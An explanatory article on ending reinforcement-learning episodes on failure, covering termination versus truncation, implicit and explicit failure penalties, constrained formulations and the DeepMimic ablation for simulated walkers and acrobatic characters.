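# Ending training episodes on failure: early termination as reward shaping and as a safety constraint in reinforcement learning

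## What it means to end an episode on failure

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its behaviour so that later attempts score higher. Much of this training happens in simulation, in separate attempts called episodes. Designers often end an episode early once it has gone wrong. For example, when a simulated two-legged walker pitches forward and its torso touches the ground, the simulator ends the episode and stands the walker up again for the next one. Early termination changes what the walker learns, because the walker receives no further scores once the episode ends.

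At every time step the walker is in some *state*, a list of numbers such as its joint angles and velocities. It takes an *action*, usually a set of joint torques, and receives a *reward*, a single number. In *Learning to Locomote*, a study of how the design of such simulated tasks affects the results, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) describe the usual reward for walking. It increases with forward speed, decreases with effort and with joints near the end of their range, and includes a constant *survival bonus* for each step on which the walker has not fallen. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* runs from a starting pose until the walker falls or reaches a time limit. The default limit in the simulators that Reda and colleagues discuss is 1,000 steps, or about 17 seconds of walking at 60 actions a second.

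The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the walker keeps following its current policy. The value is high in mid-stride and low once the walker has tilted too far to recover, even if its torso has not touched anything yet. The states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard mathematical form of such a problem.

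### The termination flag

A learning algorithm does not know the values in advance. It keeps an estimate of them and corrects the estimate after each step. Suppose the walker moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. The value of s ought to equal r plus the discounted value of s′, so the algorithm shifts its estimate of V(s) towards the target

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where d is the termination flag: 1 if the episode terminated on this step, 0 if it did not. The use of the algorithm's own estimate V(s′) inside the target goes by the name of *bootstrapping*. With d = 0 the target includes everything the walker may still earn. With d = 1 the second term vanishes and y = r.

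Suppose the reward is 1 on every step and the current estimate of V(s′) is 80. An ordinary step then has a target of 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. If the same step ends in a fall and the termination flag is set, the target is only 1, because the flag removes the future value from the sum while leaving the reward unchanged. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), a study of one-tenth-scale cars that learn to race on a real track, starts from the same target, with a collision indicator as the flag and the value of the best next action in place of V(s′). It calls the lost value a "hidden collision penalty" because the penalty appears nowhere in the reward function.

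The correction also spreads to earlier steps. Once the state just before the fall has a low value, the state before it receives a lower target through its own V(s′), and over many episodes the values fall throughout the whole stumble. The same mechanism applies outside robotics. In *ESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, a stopping rule cuts off an attempt partway through the text. The stopping step carries a failure reward with no bootstrap term after it, and the drop at that step spreads back to the earlier ones.

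Termination can equivalently be described as an ordinary transition in a decision problem that never stops. The fallen walker moves into an extra state, called an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves and in which every reward is zero. The value of this state must satisfy V = 0 + γV, and for any γ below 1 the only solution is V = 0. The target for the step into it is therefore r + γ × 0 = r, exactly what the flag produces. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses this convention, as does *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software interface for such environments. Entering the absorbing state is worse for the agent than continuing if it would otherwise have received positive rewards, and better if every further step would have brought a negative reward.

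Pole-balancing experiments in the early 1980s already ended episodes on failure. The learner had to keep a pole hinged to a cart upright by moving the cart along a short track. Its only training information was a failure signal when the pole fell past a set angle or the cart hit the end of the track.

Termination is separate from the reset that usually comes with it. When the walker falls, the simulator puts it back at the start, and the algorithm separately sets the termination flag, d = 1. Only the flag removes future reward from the target. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), which trains a four-legged robot, states explicitly that its terminations are not environment resets. They end future reward for the purposes of learning, but the simulated robot can carry on walking. In the racing example, a recovery controller has the car driving again within a few seconds of most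 collisions, yet the usual practice is to set the flag at every collision, as if the car would never receive reward again. Zero is the wrong value for a car in that position, as Honda and colleagues argue.

### Termination and truncation

*Truncation* stops data collection without implying anything about future rewards. If the walker is still upright at step 1,000, the episode ends only because of the time limit, so the algorithm keeps d = 0 and counts V(s′) as usual. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, a car may cross it on a path that would lead to a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If crossing the line truncates the episode instead, the car learns to drive as though the race continued.

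Confusing a time limit with a true termination does measurable harm. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps and bootstrapped at the time limit, and the resulting policy could hop for at least a million steps. Reda and colleagues found that the same correction helped with a different learning algorithm, especially for characters that often reach the time limit. If a task really does end at a fixed time, the limit is a true termination, and Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the policy the remaining time as an input. A hopper they trained this way learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

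Towers and colleagues call the end of an episode a termination when the state causes it and a truncation when a time limit does. That fits most cases, but a designer can treat a failure as either. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) directly tests the effect of this choice by fine-tuning an existing policy while an expert stands ready to trigger an emergency stop. In one experiment, the reward added during fine-tuning was always zero, so it did not discourage stops, but each stop counted as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at the task collapsed. With the added reward at zero, only the termination flag could explain the avoidance. The method therefore records each stop as a truncation, which ends the episode but keeps the value of the next state in the target. This evidence comes from a single setting, and the fine-tuning method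 has separate reasons for leaving the dynamics unchanged.

### Stating a limit separately

Termination makes failure expensive through the reward that the agent forgoes. The main alternative is to say outright how much failure is acceptable. A *constrained MDP* gives every step a cost cₜ alongside its reward rₜ, and sets a budget C for the total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] over policies, subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ C

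where E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Details vary. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, sum over a fixed number of steps without discounting, while Chane-Sane and colleagues discount the costs and allow a separate budget for each of several constraints.

For a walker, a natural cost in *SafeExplorer* (2026) is 1 when an episode terminates because the robot is in an unhealthy state, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise, including at the time limit. If the episode ends at the first fall, its total cost is 0 or 1, so without discounting the expected cost is the probability of falling. A budget of 0.05 would permit, on average, one fall in twenty episodes. Sun and colleagues use "binary" for the strictest case, where the budget is zero and the policy must never incur a cost. One of their examples is a simulated walker that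 must move as fast as it can without ever falling.

This formulation keeps reward and cost separate, so covering more distance cannot make up for a fall beyond the budget. Plain early termination has no C. How many falls the finished policy allows depends on how much future reward the agent loses with each fall. That amount changes whenever the designer changes the rewards or the discount factor, and it also changes during training as the policy improves.

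### Why designers terminate

Designers end episodes on failure for at least three purposes: to save samples, to discourage a behaviour, and to enforce a limit. Each purpose has different requirements, and many published environments are designed for more than one.

The standard example of termination to save samples is ending a walker's episode when its torso touches the ground. A beginner that falls at step 40 of a 1,000-step episode would otherwise spend 960 steps lying down, which would teach it little about walking. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) ends episodes on such contacts partly to keep the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the floor. Sun and colleagues point out that the best policy for a task like this would not fall anyway, so termination need not change the final behaviour, only the time it takes to get there. The benefit here comes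 from the shorter episode, and the loss of future value is close to a side effect. Truncating at the fall would save the same steps, but the target would then include the estimated value of a fallen walker. The algorithm never sees what happens after the fall, and Pardo and colleagues caution that bootstrapping works only with reliable predictions.

With collisions, the aim is more often to discourage a behaviour. For the racing car, the termination condition is that the next state is a collision with the track boundary. The designer wants fewer crashes but will accept some for the sake of speed, since the fastest line passes close to the walls, so the size of the loss matters. The reward that Honda and colleagues use includes a collision penalty proportional to the car's speed just before impact, and a termination flag adds the hidden penalty on top. In simulation, their cars learned to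 drive faster when the target continued past a collision than when the collision was terminal. Their full method also subtracts a running average from the rewards, so the flag may not account for all of that gain.

Ending an episode when the torque at a joint exceeds what the motor can safely bear is a case of enforcement. Chane-Sane and colleagues impose such a limit on every joint of their robot to prevent damage to the actuators, and argue that a limit with a clear physical meaning should not depend on a search for the right weight in the reward function. Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, take the same approach with a powered exoskeleton that carries a disabled person. Their episodes end, among other conditions, when power consumption reaches 3 kW or when a joint hits its mechanical stop too fast. They add that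 bounding a quantity in the simulator does not enforce the limit on the real machine. A policy can go on commanding torques above a simulated cap because the simulator trims the excess, whereas ending the episode gives the policy an incentive to stay below the limit. Success is also measured more strictly than for collisions. The violation rate, which is the share of time steps on which the policy breaks the limit, should be at or near zero, and some loss of performance is acceptable to achieve this.

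The exoskeleton also shows that these purposes can conflict. Duburcq and colleagues say that termination conditions improve sample efficiency by confining the search to sensible movements. But when they removed the conditions that served safety and transfer to the real device, training converged in around 30 million steps, while the full method could need 100 million. They judged the resulting policy too dangerous to use on the exoskeleton.

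## How much a termination costs the agent, and how large a penalty must be

How strongly termination should deter failure depends on whether the goal is to save samples, discourage crashes or protect a motor. Early termination can deter failure much more than the designer expects, and it can also encourage failure instead.

### The implicit penalty

The amount that the termination flag removes from the learning target is the *implicit penalty*:

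implicit penalty = γV(s′)

where s′ is the state that the agent would have reached if the episode had gone on.

An agent that receives the same reward r on every step forever has a value of r + γr + γ²r + …, which sums to r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a reward of +1 per step, continuing is worth 100, and an agent whose fall ends the episode loses 0.99 × 100 = 99. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the loss to 999, which makes the deterrent about ten times as strong.

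Those figures hold for a policy that would otherwise never fall. Early in training, a policy that would have stayed up for only another 40 steps loses about 33, so the deterrent triples during training even if the reward function doesn't change.

Now suppose that the reward is −0.1 on every step, which a designer might choose to hurry the agent towards a goal, and that the current policy never gets there. Continuing is worth −10, so the implicit penalty is 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9. Because this penalty is negative, ending the episode raises the agent's return by 9.9. Adding a one-off crash penalty of 5 would reduce the gain to 4.9, but crashing would still give the higher return. Some trained policies do crash on purpose for this reason.

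How much the termination flag adds to the penalty for failure depends on the reward the agent would have received afterward. If a fallen walker cannot get up and earns nothing on the ground, V(s′) is near zero with or without the flag, because the fall has already ended the reward for walking. If the walker would otherwise keep collecting +1 per step after falling, it loses that reward only because of the flag.

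### When ending beats continuing

Suppose that one available action ends the episode, with reward r_end and a terminal penalty P. Another action earns r_go and leads on to s′. Ending gives the higher return when

r_end − P > r_go + γV(s′)

If the two immediate rewards are equal, this reduces to P + γV(s′) < 0, so the agent gains by ending the episode when the explicit and implicit penalties have a negative sum. To prevent this, P must exceed −γV(s′) wherever the agent can end the episode, so the states with the lowest values determine how large P must be.

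With a fixed crash penalty, an agent can learn a policy that behaves well in some places and badly in others. If the reward is −0.1 a step, −5 for crashing and 10 for reaching the goal, and γ = 0.99, then continuing from a state N steps short of the goal is worth −10(1 − γᴺ) + 10γᴺ. Continuing is better than crashing immediately only when the goal is less than about 140 steps away. Tests that always start near the goal would not reveal the problem.

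Immediate rewards matter when the agent expects little future reward. A lunge that earns 2 more than a careful step but ends in a fall is a poor choice for a walker that would lose 99 in future reward, and a good one for a beginner that would lose only 1.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer who adds the same constant c to every reward might expect the best policy to stay the same. In a task that never terminates, it does. Every policy gains c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so all returns rise equally. If an episode ends after T steps, however, the agent collects the constant only T times, and the gain is

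c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) − γᵀ × c/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty of c/(1 − γ), discounted according to when the episode ends. Adding c to the reward at every step therefore affects the choice of policy in the same way as a terminal penalty of c/(1 − γ). If c is negative, the agent in effect receives a reward for ending the episode.

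For example, a sprinting policy might earn 3 per step for 50 steps and then fall, while a careful policy earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the sprinting policy has a return of 118.5 and the careful policy 100, so sprinting is better. Adding 1 to every reward changes the returns to 158 and 200, which makes the careful policy better even though the physics and the differences between the rewards are the same. If the fall did not end the episode, and the walker lay on the ground earning 0 per step before the change and 1 after it, the returns after the change would be 218.5 and 200, and sprinting would keep its lead of 18.5.

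The asymmetry arises because the constant is added in every state except the absorbing one, where the reward stays at zero. The theory of *potential-based shaping* leads to the same conclusion. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. These additions cancel along any path, so the optimal policies don't change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that, in tasks that end, what remains after the cancelling must not depend on the agent's actions. Designers usually ensure this by setting Φ to zero at every terminal state. A constant reward c breaks the condition because it corresponds to Φ = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, including at terminal states. To make the constant harmless, the designer would have to add a further γc/(1 − γ) to the reward on the last step, which is the discounted sum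 of the constant rewards the agent would have received after termination.

The constant can be arbitrary when a reward function is inferred from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, as in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). Adding a constant to the learned function can leave its fit to those choices unchanged, and the data then do not determine whether ending an episode is desirable. The paper proposes including transitions from the absorbing state to itself in the training data, with their reward fixed at zero.

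### The survival bonus in practice

A survival bonus is the most familiar constant of this kind. Reda and colleagues used TD3, a standard learning algorithm, to train policies on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and ten random seeds for each. They left the bonus out of the test scores to make the comparison fair. Their discount factor was 0.99, so by the equivalence above the two positive bonuses correspond to terminal penalties of 100 and 500.

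With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forward. With a bonus of 1, the simulator's default, it walked and earned a much higher test reward than in the other two groups. With a bonus of 5, it kept its balance but never took a step.

The falling walker fits the inequality. Diving forward earns some reward for speed, and without a bonus, an untrained walker has little future reward to lose. The standing walker needs a different explanation. Even with a bonus of 5, standing still is probably not the best policy, since a walker that moves forward without falling collects the same bonus plus the reward for speed. Reda and colleagues describe both failures as local minima, meaning solutions that small changes to the policy do not improve. A walker that has learned to stand will presumably fall on most of its first attempts at a step, and each fall loses it a long run of bonuses. The policy got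 stuck at standing more easily when it chose target joint angles instead of torques, because one fixed set of targets is enough to hold a standing pose.

So a bonus can be large enough to make walking the best policy and still stop the learner from finding that policy. The experiment tested only one body and one algorithm, and Reda and colleagues caution that other algorithms may respond differently.

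### A finite penalty is enough

An explicit terminal penalty lets the designer choose how strongly to deter failure without rewarding the agent for idling. How large the penalty must be depends on how early the agent has to act to avoid failure. For example, a car may be travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. It has not hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent the collision. The car is already outside the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

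Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty is enough to keep the best policy inside the kernel. Their constrained problem is to find the highest return among policies that never fail. Their penalised problem drops the constraint and subtracts a penalty p once, when the agent fails. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that every doomed state leads to failure within some maximum number of steps, H. If p is above some threshold p*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is then also safe and optimal for the constrained one.

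The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel. A policy that stays inside never pays the penalty, so raising p leaves its return alone. Outside the kernel, failure comes within H steps whatever the agent does, so the value of a doomed state is at most

R(1 − γᴴ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᴴp

where R is the highest reward available there. This bound falls without limit as p grows. At some point even the best doomed state is worth so much less than the worst viable one that no immediate reward justifies crossing over. Raising p further lowers only the values of states that the best policy never visits, which is why a penalty above the threshold does not distort the optimum.

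The threshold depends strongly on the rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simplified satellite, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With a discount factor of 0.6 and a reward of 1 for being exactly at the target orbit, any positive penalty worked. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the target altitude at any speed, it could collect reward while passing through that altitude on its way to failure, and the penalty had to reach 111. Another reward, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of 136 because it made some viable states unattractive.

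In both cases the reward roughly approximated what the designer wanted. The required penalty is larger when the agent can collect reward in states where failure is already unavoidable, and when it must incur negative reward to stay safe.

### Calculating a sufficient penalty

The exact threshold depends on dynamics the designer rarely knows. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a bound that depends only on the smallest and largest possible rewards, r_min and r_max, the discount factor, and H, again the longest time a doomed state can take to fail. Like Massiani and colleagues, they assume deterministic dynamics. They apply the penalty C at every step after failure, forever, as though the absorbing state had a reward of −C.

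Take an action that leads out of the kernel. At best it earns r_max on each of the next H steps and then −C for ever:

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

An action that stays inside the kernel earns at least r_min for ever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). Safety requires that the first amount be smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

In an ordinary program, the episode ends at the failure and the designer applies a single penalty. The equivalent single penalty, applied on arrival in the failed state, is C/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 10.6 when H is 10 and about 173 when H is 100. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the path to failure gives the maximum reward on every step and the safe path gives the minimum forever, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

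The table gives the single charge for other settings.

| Discount factor | Rewards 0 to 1, H = 10 | Rewards 0 to 1, H = 100 | Rewards −1 to 0, H = 10 | Rewards −1 to 0, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.4 | 3,358 | 33.4 | 3,378 |
| 0.99 | 10.6 | 173 | 111 | 273 |
| 0.999 | 10.1 | 105 | 1,010 | 1,105 |

Lowering every reward by 1 raises the required penalty by 1/(1 − γ). The required penalty is also large when γ is low, because discounting leaves a failure 100 steps away with little effect on the agent's return. When γ is high and rewards are negative, ending the episode avoids many future losses, which the penalty must outweigh. Massiani and colleagues found this pattern in a model of a robot on a shelf, where the required penalty was high at very low γ, fell as γ increased, and then rose again.

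The physics of the task can give a rough value for H. A car travelling at 30 metres a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in just under four seconds, so at ten decisions a second, H is about 38. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the one-time penalty is then about 47.

Termination needs no explicit penalty when the bound holds with C = 0, which requires r_min > r_max(1 − γᴴ). At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the lowest reward on the safe path must exceed about 10% of the highest reward available anywhere. At H = 100, it must exceed about 63%. Few locomotion rewards are likely to meet the requirement at H = 100 without a large survival bonus.

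Thomas and colleagues tested the penalty on four simulated robots. They removed the survival bonus from three of them so that the task reward would not already encode the safety goal. Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics, simulates ten steps ahead from states the agent has visited, and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. It matched or beat the returns of several constraint-based methods with a fraction of the safety violations. Comparing it with the same algorithm at C = 0, which amounts to plain early termination, tests the penalty more directly. That version learned about as quickly but committed more violations.

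Setting H to ten steps worked slightly better than setting it to five, but the number was not based on measurements of how long each robot takes to fall. If the true H is longer, the bound guarantees nothing, though the penalty may still help.

### Learning the penalty during training

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) instead have the agent estimate the penalty while it learns the task. They define the *Minmax penalty* as the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards are. A policy counts as safe here if it minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so the definition still applies when chance keeps that probability above zero.

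Two properties of the environment bound the penalty. One is the *diameter* D, roughly the longest time that a policy takes on average to reach a terminal state. The other is *controllability*, K for short, the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. A riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in reward over a safer one, and it pays the penalty at least K more often. A penalty larger than

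(r_max − r_min) × D/K

is therefore always enough. With rewards between 0 and 1, a diameter of 100 steps and policies whose failure rates differ by as little as one percentage point, the formula gives 10,000. A smaller penalty may do, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

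Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, therefore use a simple estimate. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition. The method works with any base learning algorithm and adds no setting to tune. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100 before any penalty is applied, so the penalty starts at no more than 100. It can then grow, because it reduces the value of states just before a failure. This lowers the minimum, so repeated failures can keep raising the penalty.

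In a grid world with a pool of lava, where the agent's moves sometimes slipped, the learned policy took a short or a long route to the goal depending on how often the agent slipped. More slipping also led to a larger learned penalty. A harder test was a Safety Gym navigation task, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal among hazards. The competing methods, including two that enforce an explicit cost constraint with the budget set to zero, earned high returns but still collided relatively often. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their method learned safer policies, which still reached the goal when doing so did not compromise safety. These policies earned lower returns because they took detours, while the reward in this task favours heading towards the goal.

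These results support using the estimate in practice, but they do not show that the difference between two learned values is close to the true Minmax penalty. Both values may be badly wrong early in training.

### The cost of an oversized penalty

Any penalty above the threshold does not change the optimum, but that alone does not justify choosing an arbitrarily large one, such as a million. The theorem describes only optimal policies, and a learner has to reach one from a poor start using noisy estimates.

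The first drawback of a large penalty is that the agent explores less. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty C by hand at several levels, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but reward grew more slowly. An agent that has just received a large penalty for falling tends to avoid the movements that preceded the fall, including some it needs for walking.

A large penalty also makes returns noisier. If a policy fails in one episode out of a hundred, a penalty of 10.6 adds a standard deviation of about 1 to the return, while a penalty of 1,000 adds about 100. That much noise makes it very hard to detect a change in gait worth 3 points, which would be visible with the smaller penalty. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained learning, lists noisier gradients and overly conservative policies among the drawbacks of large penalty coefficients.

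The theorem relies on values inside the viability kernel being independent of values outside it, but a neural network represents both with the same parameters. Fitting an extreme value on one side of the boundary can therefore distort the network's estimates on the other. Massiani and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with such approximations. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice in practice.

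Many current algorithms also reward the policy for acting randomly, which helps exploration. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty is exact under such a reward, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. A larger penalty can make that probability as small as the designer wants. Above a finite threshold, the single most likely action in each state is safe, so a designer can train with randomness and deploy a policy that always takes that action. But a high enough *temperature*, the weight on randomness, outweighs any fixed penalty. In a hopping task with a penalty of 500, higher temperatures made the policies more robust to disturbances and their gait slower. In some training runs, the hopper stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

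### When no policy is perfectly safe

On a real robot, the same action does not always have the same result, because of gusts, slippery patches and sensor errors. If these disturbances have a known limit, the designer can plan for the worst of them. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which a policy can avoid failure under any disturbance within that limit. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to hold for such a kernel but have not proved it.

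Unbounded disturbances can leave the kernel empty. Every policy then has some chance of failing, so the result that larger penalties preserve the optimum no longer applies. Suppose a walker on rough ground earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of falling on each step. Standing still earns nothing and carries a 0.1% chance of falling per step. With γ = 0.99 and a terminal penalty P, walking is worth (1 − 0.01P)/0.0199 and standing is worth −0.001P/0.01099. Walking is better if P is below about 122, and standing is better if P is above it. Either policy can end in a fall, and there is no threshold above which the designer can ignore the size of P. The penalty sets the trade-off between falls and reward, so a designer who wants the walker to walk has to decide how much a fall matters.

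The Minmax penalty settles this trade-off in favour of safety. In this example it would lead the robot to stand, because standing has the lower chance of failure at any moment. That is sensible if a fall destroys the robot, but much less so if a fall causes a minute's delay.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random dynamics, but its assumptions rule out any valid penalty. They call a choice safe if the lowest achievable probability of eventual failure after it is below some level p. They assume that any other choice leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, a valid penalty exists only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they also note that q cannot exceed p, so this condition is never met. Assuming a clear gap between the failure rates of safe and unsafe choices would fix this. Without such a gap, the required penalty can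 grow without limit, for the same reason that K appears in the denominator of the Minmax bound.

A penalty also works poorly for setting a chosen failure rate. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a safe action that earns nothing and a risky action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The designer wants to allow the risky action with a probability of at most 10%. The best policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same return, so nothing steers the learner towards 10%. With an explicit constraint, the designer can set the 10% limit directly.

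If the designer requires zero violations in a task where that is impossible, raising the penalty makes matters worse. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason under a worst-case cost limit, considers what happens as the penalty grows to infinity. If some policy can stay within the limit, the optimal policy's return stays finite, and its probability of a violation must be zero. If no policy can, every return falls to minus infinity, and the learner cannot tell which policy is least bad. The paper suggests checking feasibility before training. The designer runs a model trained by imitation, records the worst-case costs of its correct answers, and sets the limit at a high quantile of those costs, so that at least some known behaviour satisfies it.

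## Choosing termination conditions for falls and tracking errors

A designer who wants to penalize failure first has to decide which events count as failure. Researchers in physics-based character animation have compared several definitions. In their work, an animator supplies a motion clip, a short recording of a person walking or doing a backflip, and a learning algorithm trains a simulated body to reproduce the movement under gravity, friction and limited strength.

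The clip contains only poses, so the policy has to find forces that produce them. In the method of Peng and colleagues, the policy acts 30 times a second. Its inputs are the positions and velocities of the body parts and a *phase*, a number that runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. Its outputs are target angles for the joints, and a simple feedback rule at each joint, much like a damped spring, converts the target into a torque. The reward measures how closely the body matches the clip at that moment:

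r = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each term is 1 for a perfect match and shrinks exponentially with the squared error. The centre-of-mass term is 0.90 when the centre of mass is 10 cm from where it should be, and 0.08 when it is 50 cm away.

### Starting in the middle of the clip

If every episode of backflip training begins with the character standing at the first frame of the motion, the character has to learn the takeoff before it experiences the rotation. It has little reason to do so, because until it can land, jumping ends in a crash and receives less reward than staying on the ground.

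*Reference state initialization* avoids this by starting each episode at a random moment of the clip, with the body in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded velocity. Some episodes start upside down in mid-air and others just before touchdown, so the character can learn to land before it can jump. Starting in mid-air is easy in a simulator but much harder with a physical robot.

Starting episodes at random points in the clip also makes strict termination workable. If every episode started at the first frame and ended at the first mistake, the algorithm would collect almost no data on the later parts of the clip until the character had mastered the earlier ones. With random starts, even episodes lasting a fraction of a second together cover the whole clip.

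When episodes start at uniformly random points in a motion, training spends as much time on the easy parts as on the hard ones. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, start more episodes in segments where the current policy's expected return is low, while still choosing a fifth of the starts uniformly. This greatly sped up learning of an Indian dance with several full turns, helped with a backflip, and made little difference to a walking turn.

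### Ground contact and distance from the clip

The older kind of condition is forbidden ground contact. Peng and colleagues end an episode when certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touch the ground. The test takes little compute and needs no motion clip, but the list of forbidden parts has to suit the skill, since a list made for walking would end every attempt at a forward roll. The test also responds late, because the character may have been beyond recovery for several steps by the time its torso reaches the ground. It cannot detect failures that leave the character on its feet.

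The other kind compares the body with the clip at every step and ends the episode when they are too far apart. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* to train a simulated human body driven by 416 muscles. They track 17 points, including the head, elbows, knees and toes, and measure each point's position relative to the pelvis. An episode ends when the average error over these points exceeds 0.5 m, or when the pelvis is more than 0.5 m from its recorded position.

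Measuring body positions relative to the pelvis keeps small errors in stride length from adding up and ending the episode. After a minute of good walking, a character may be a metre from where the recorded person was, which would break a strict limit on absolute position even though nothing is wrong with the gait. A separate limit on the pelvis caps this drift, and the designer can set it independently. Averaging the error over the body makes the condition much less sensitive to one badly placed limb than to a collapse of the whole posture. In a 17-point average, a hand that is a metre out of place adds only about 6 cm.

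### The 2018 ablation

Peng and colleagues tested reference state initialization and early termination with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. They trained policies for four skills with both techniques together and with each alone. Without early termination, every training episode ran for the full 20 seconds. For the final test, they started every episode from the same fixed state and switched termination off for all policies, so a policy that fell could go on collecting reward on the ground. The table gives the average return on a scale from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible).

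| Trained with | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both techniques | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.980 |
| Early termination only | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.981 |
| Initialization only | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.974 |

Removing early termination more than halved the return on all three acrobatic skills. Judged by return, removing the random starts did much less harm, but the backflip policy trained without them never learned to turn over in the air. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, and still scored 0.730 because it matched the clip fairly well before and after the missing flip. Most of the results come from a single training run, so the spinkick's improvement of 0.010 without random starts means little. The drops of more than 0.4 without early termination are far too large to dismiss for that reason, and Peng and colleagues report that the behaviour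 was consistent when they repeated runs.

DeepMimic gives two reasons why termination helps. The first is that it removes a bad solution in which the character falls over and mimes the movement lying on the floor. The character can still collect reward this way, because it can bend its knees and swing its arms in time with the clip while on its back. If it matched every joint angle and velocity, it would earn 0.75 per step, even with its hands, feet and centre of mass in the wrong place. The policies trained without termination scored about 0.36, which miming could easily earn. At the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a fallen character that earns 0.37 per step has a future value of about 7.4. Termination removes nearly all of that, so the implicit penalty here comes from reward that the agent could have collected after failing.

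The second reason is that stopping at the fall keeps useless samples out of the data. Peng and colleagues compare the problem to training a classifier on data dominated by one class. Without early termination, much of the network's capacity would go into modelling a character that is struggling on the ground and can rarely get back to the clip.

The ablation does not separate the two reasons, because ending the episode both removes the future reward and stops the useless samples. Two further runs could separate them. One would truncate the episode at the fall, which would keep samples of the agent lying on the floor out of the data but leave the estimated value of lying there in the target. The other would set the termination flag at the fall but let the simulation continue, which would remove that value from the target but keep the samples. If truncation alone recovered most of the return,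 the gain would come mainly from leaving out those samples.

### Why walking barely changes

Walking scored 0.974 without early termination and 0.980 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with one run. Peng and colleagues don't explain this result. Wasted data cannot fully explain it, because a policy just starting to learn to walk also falls within about a second and spends most of a 20-second episode on the floor.

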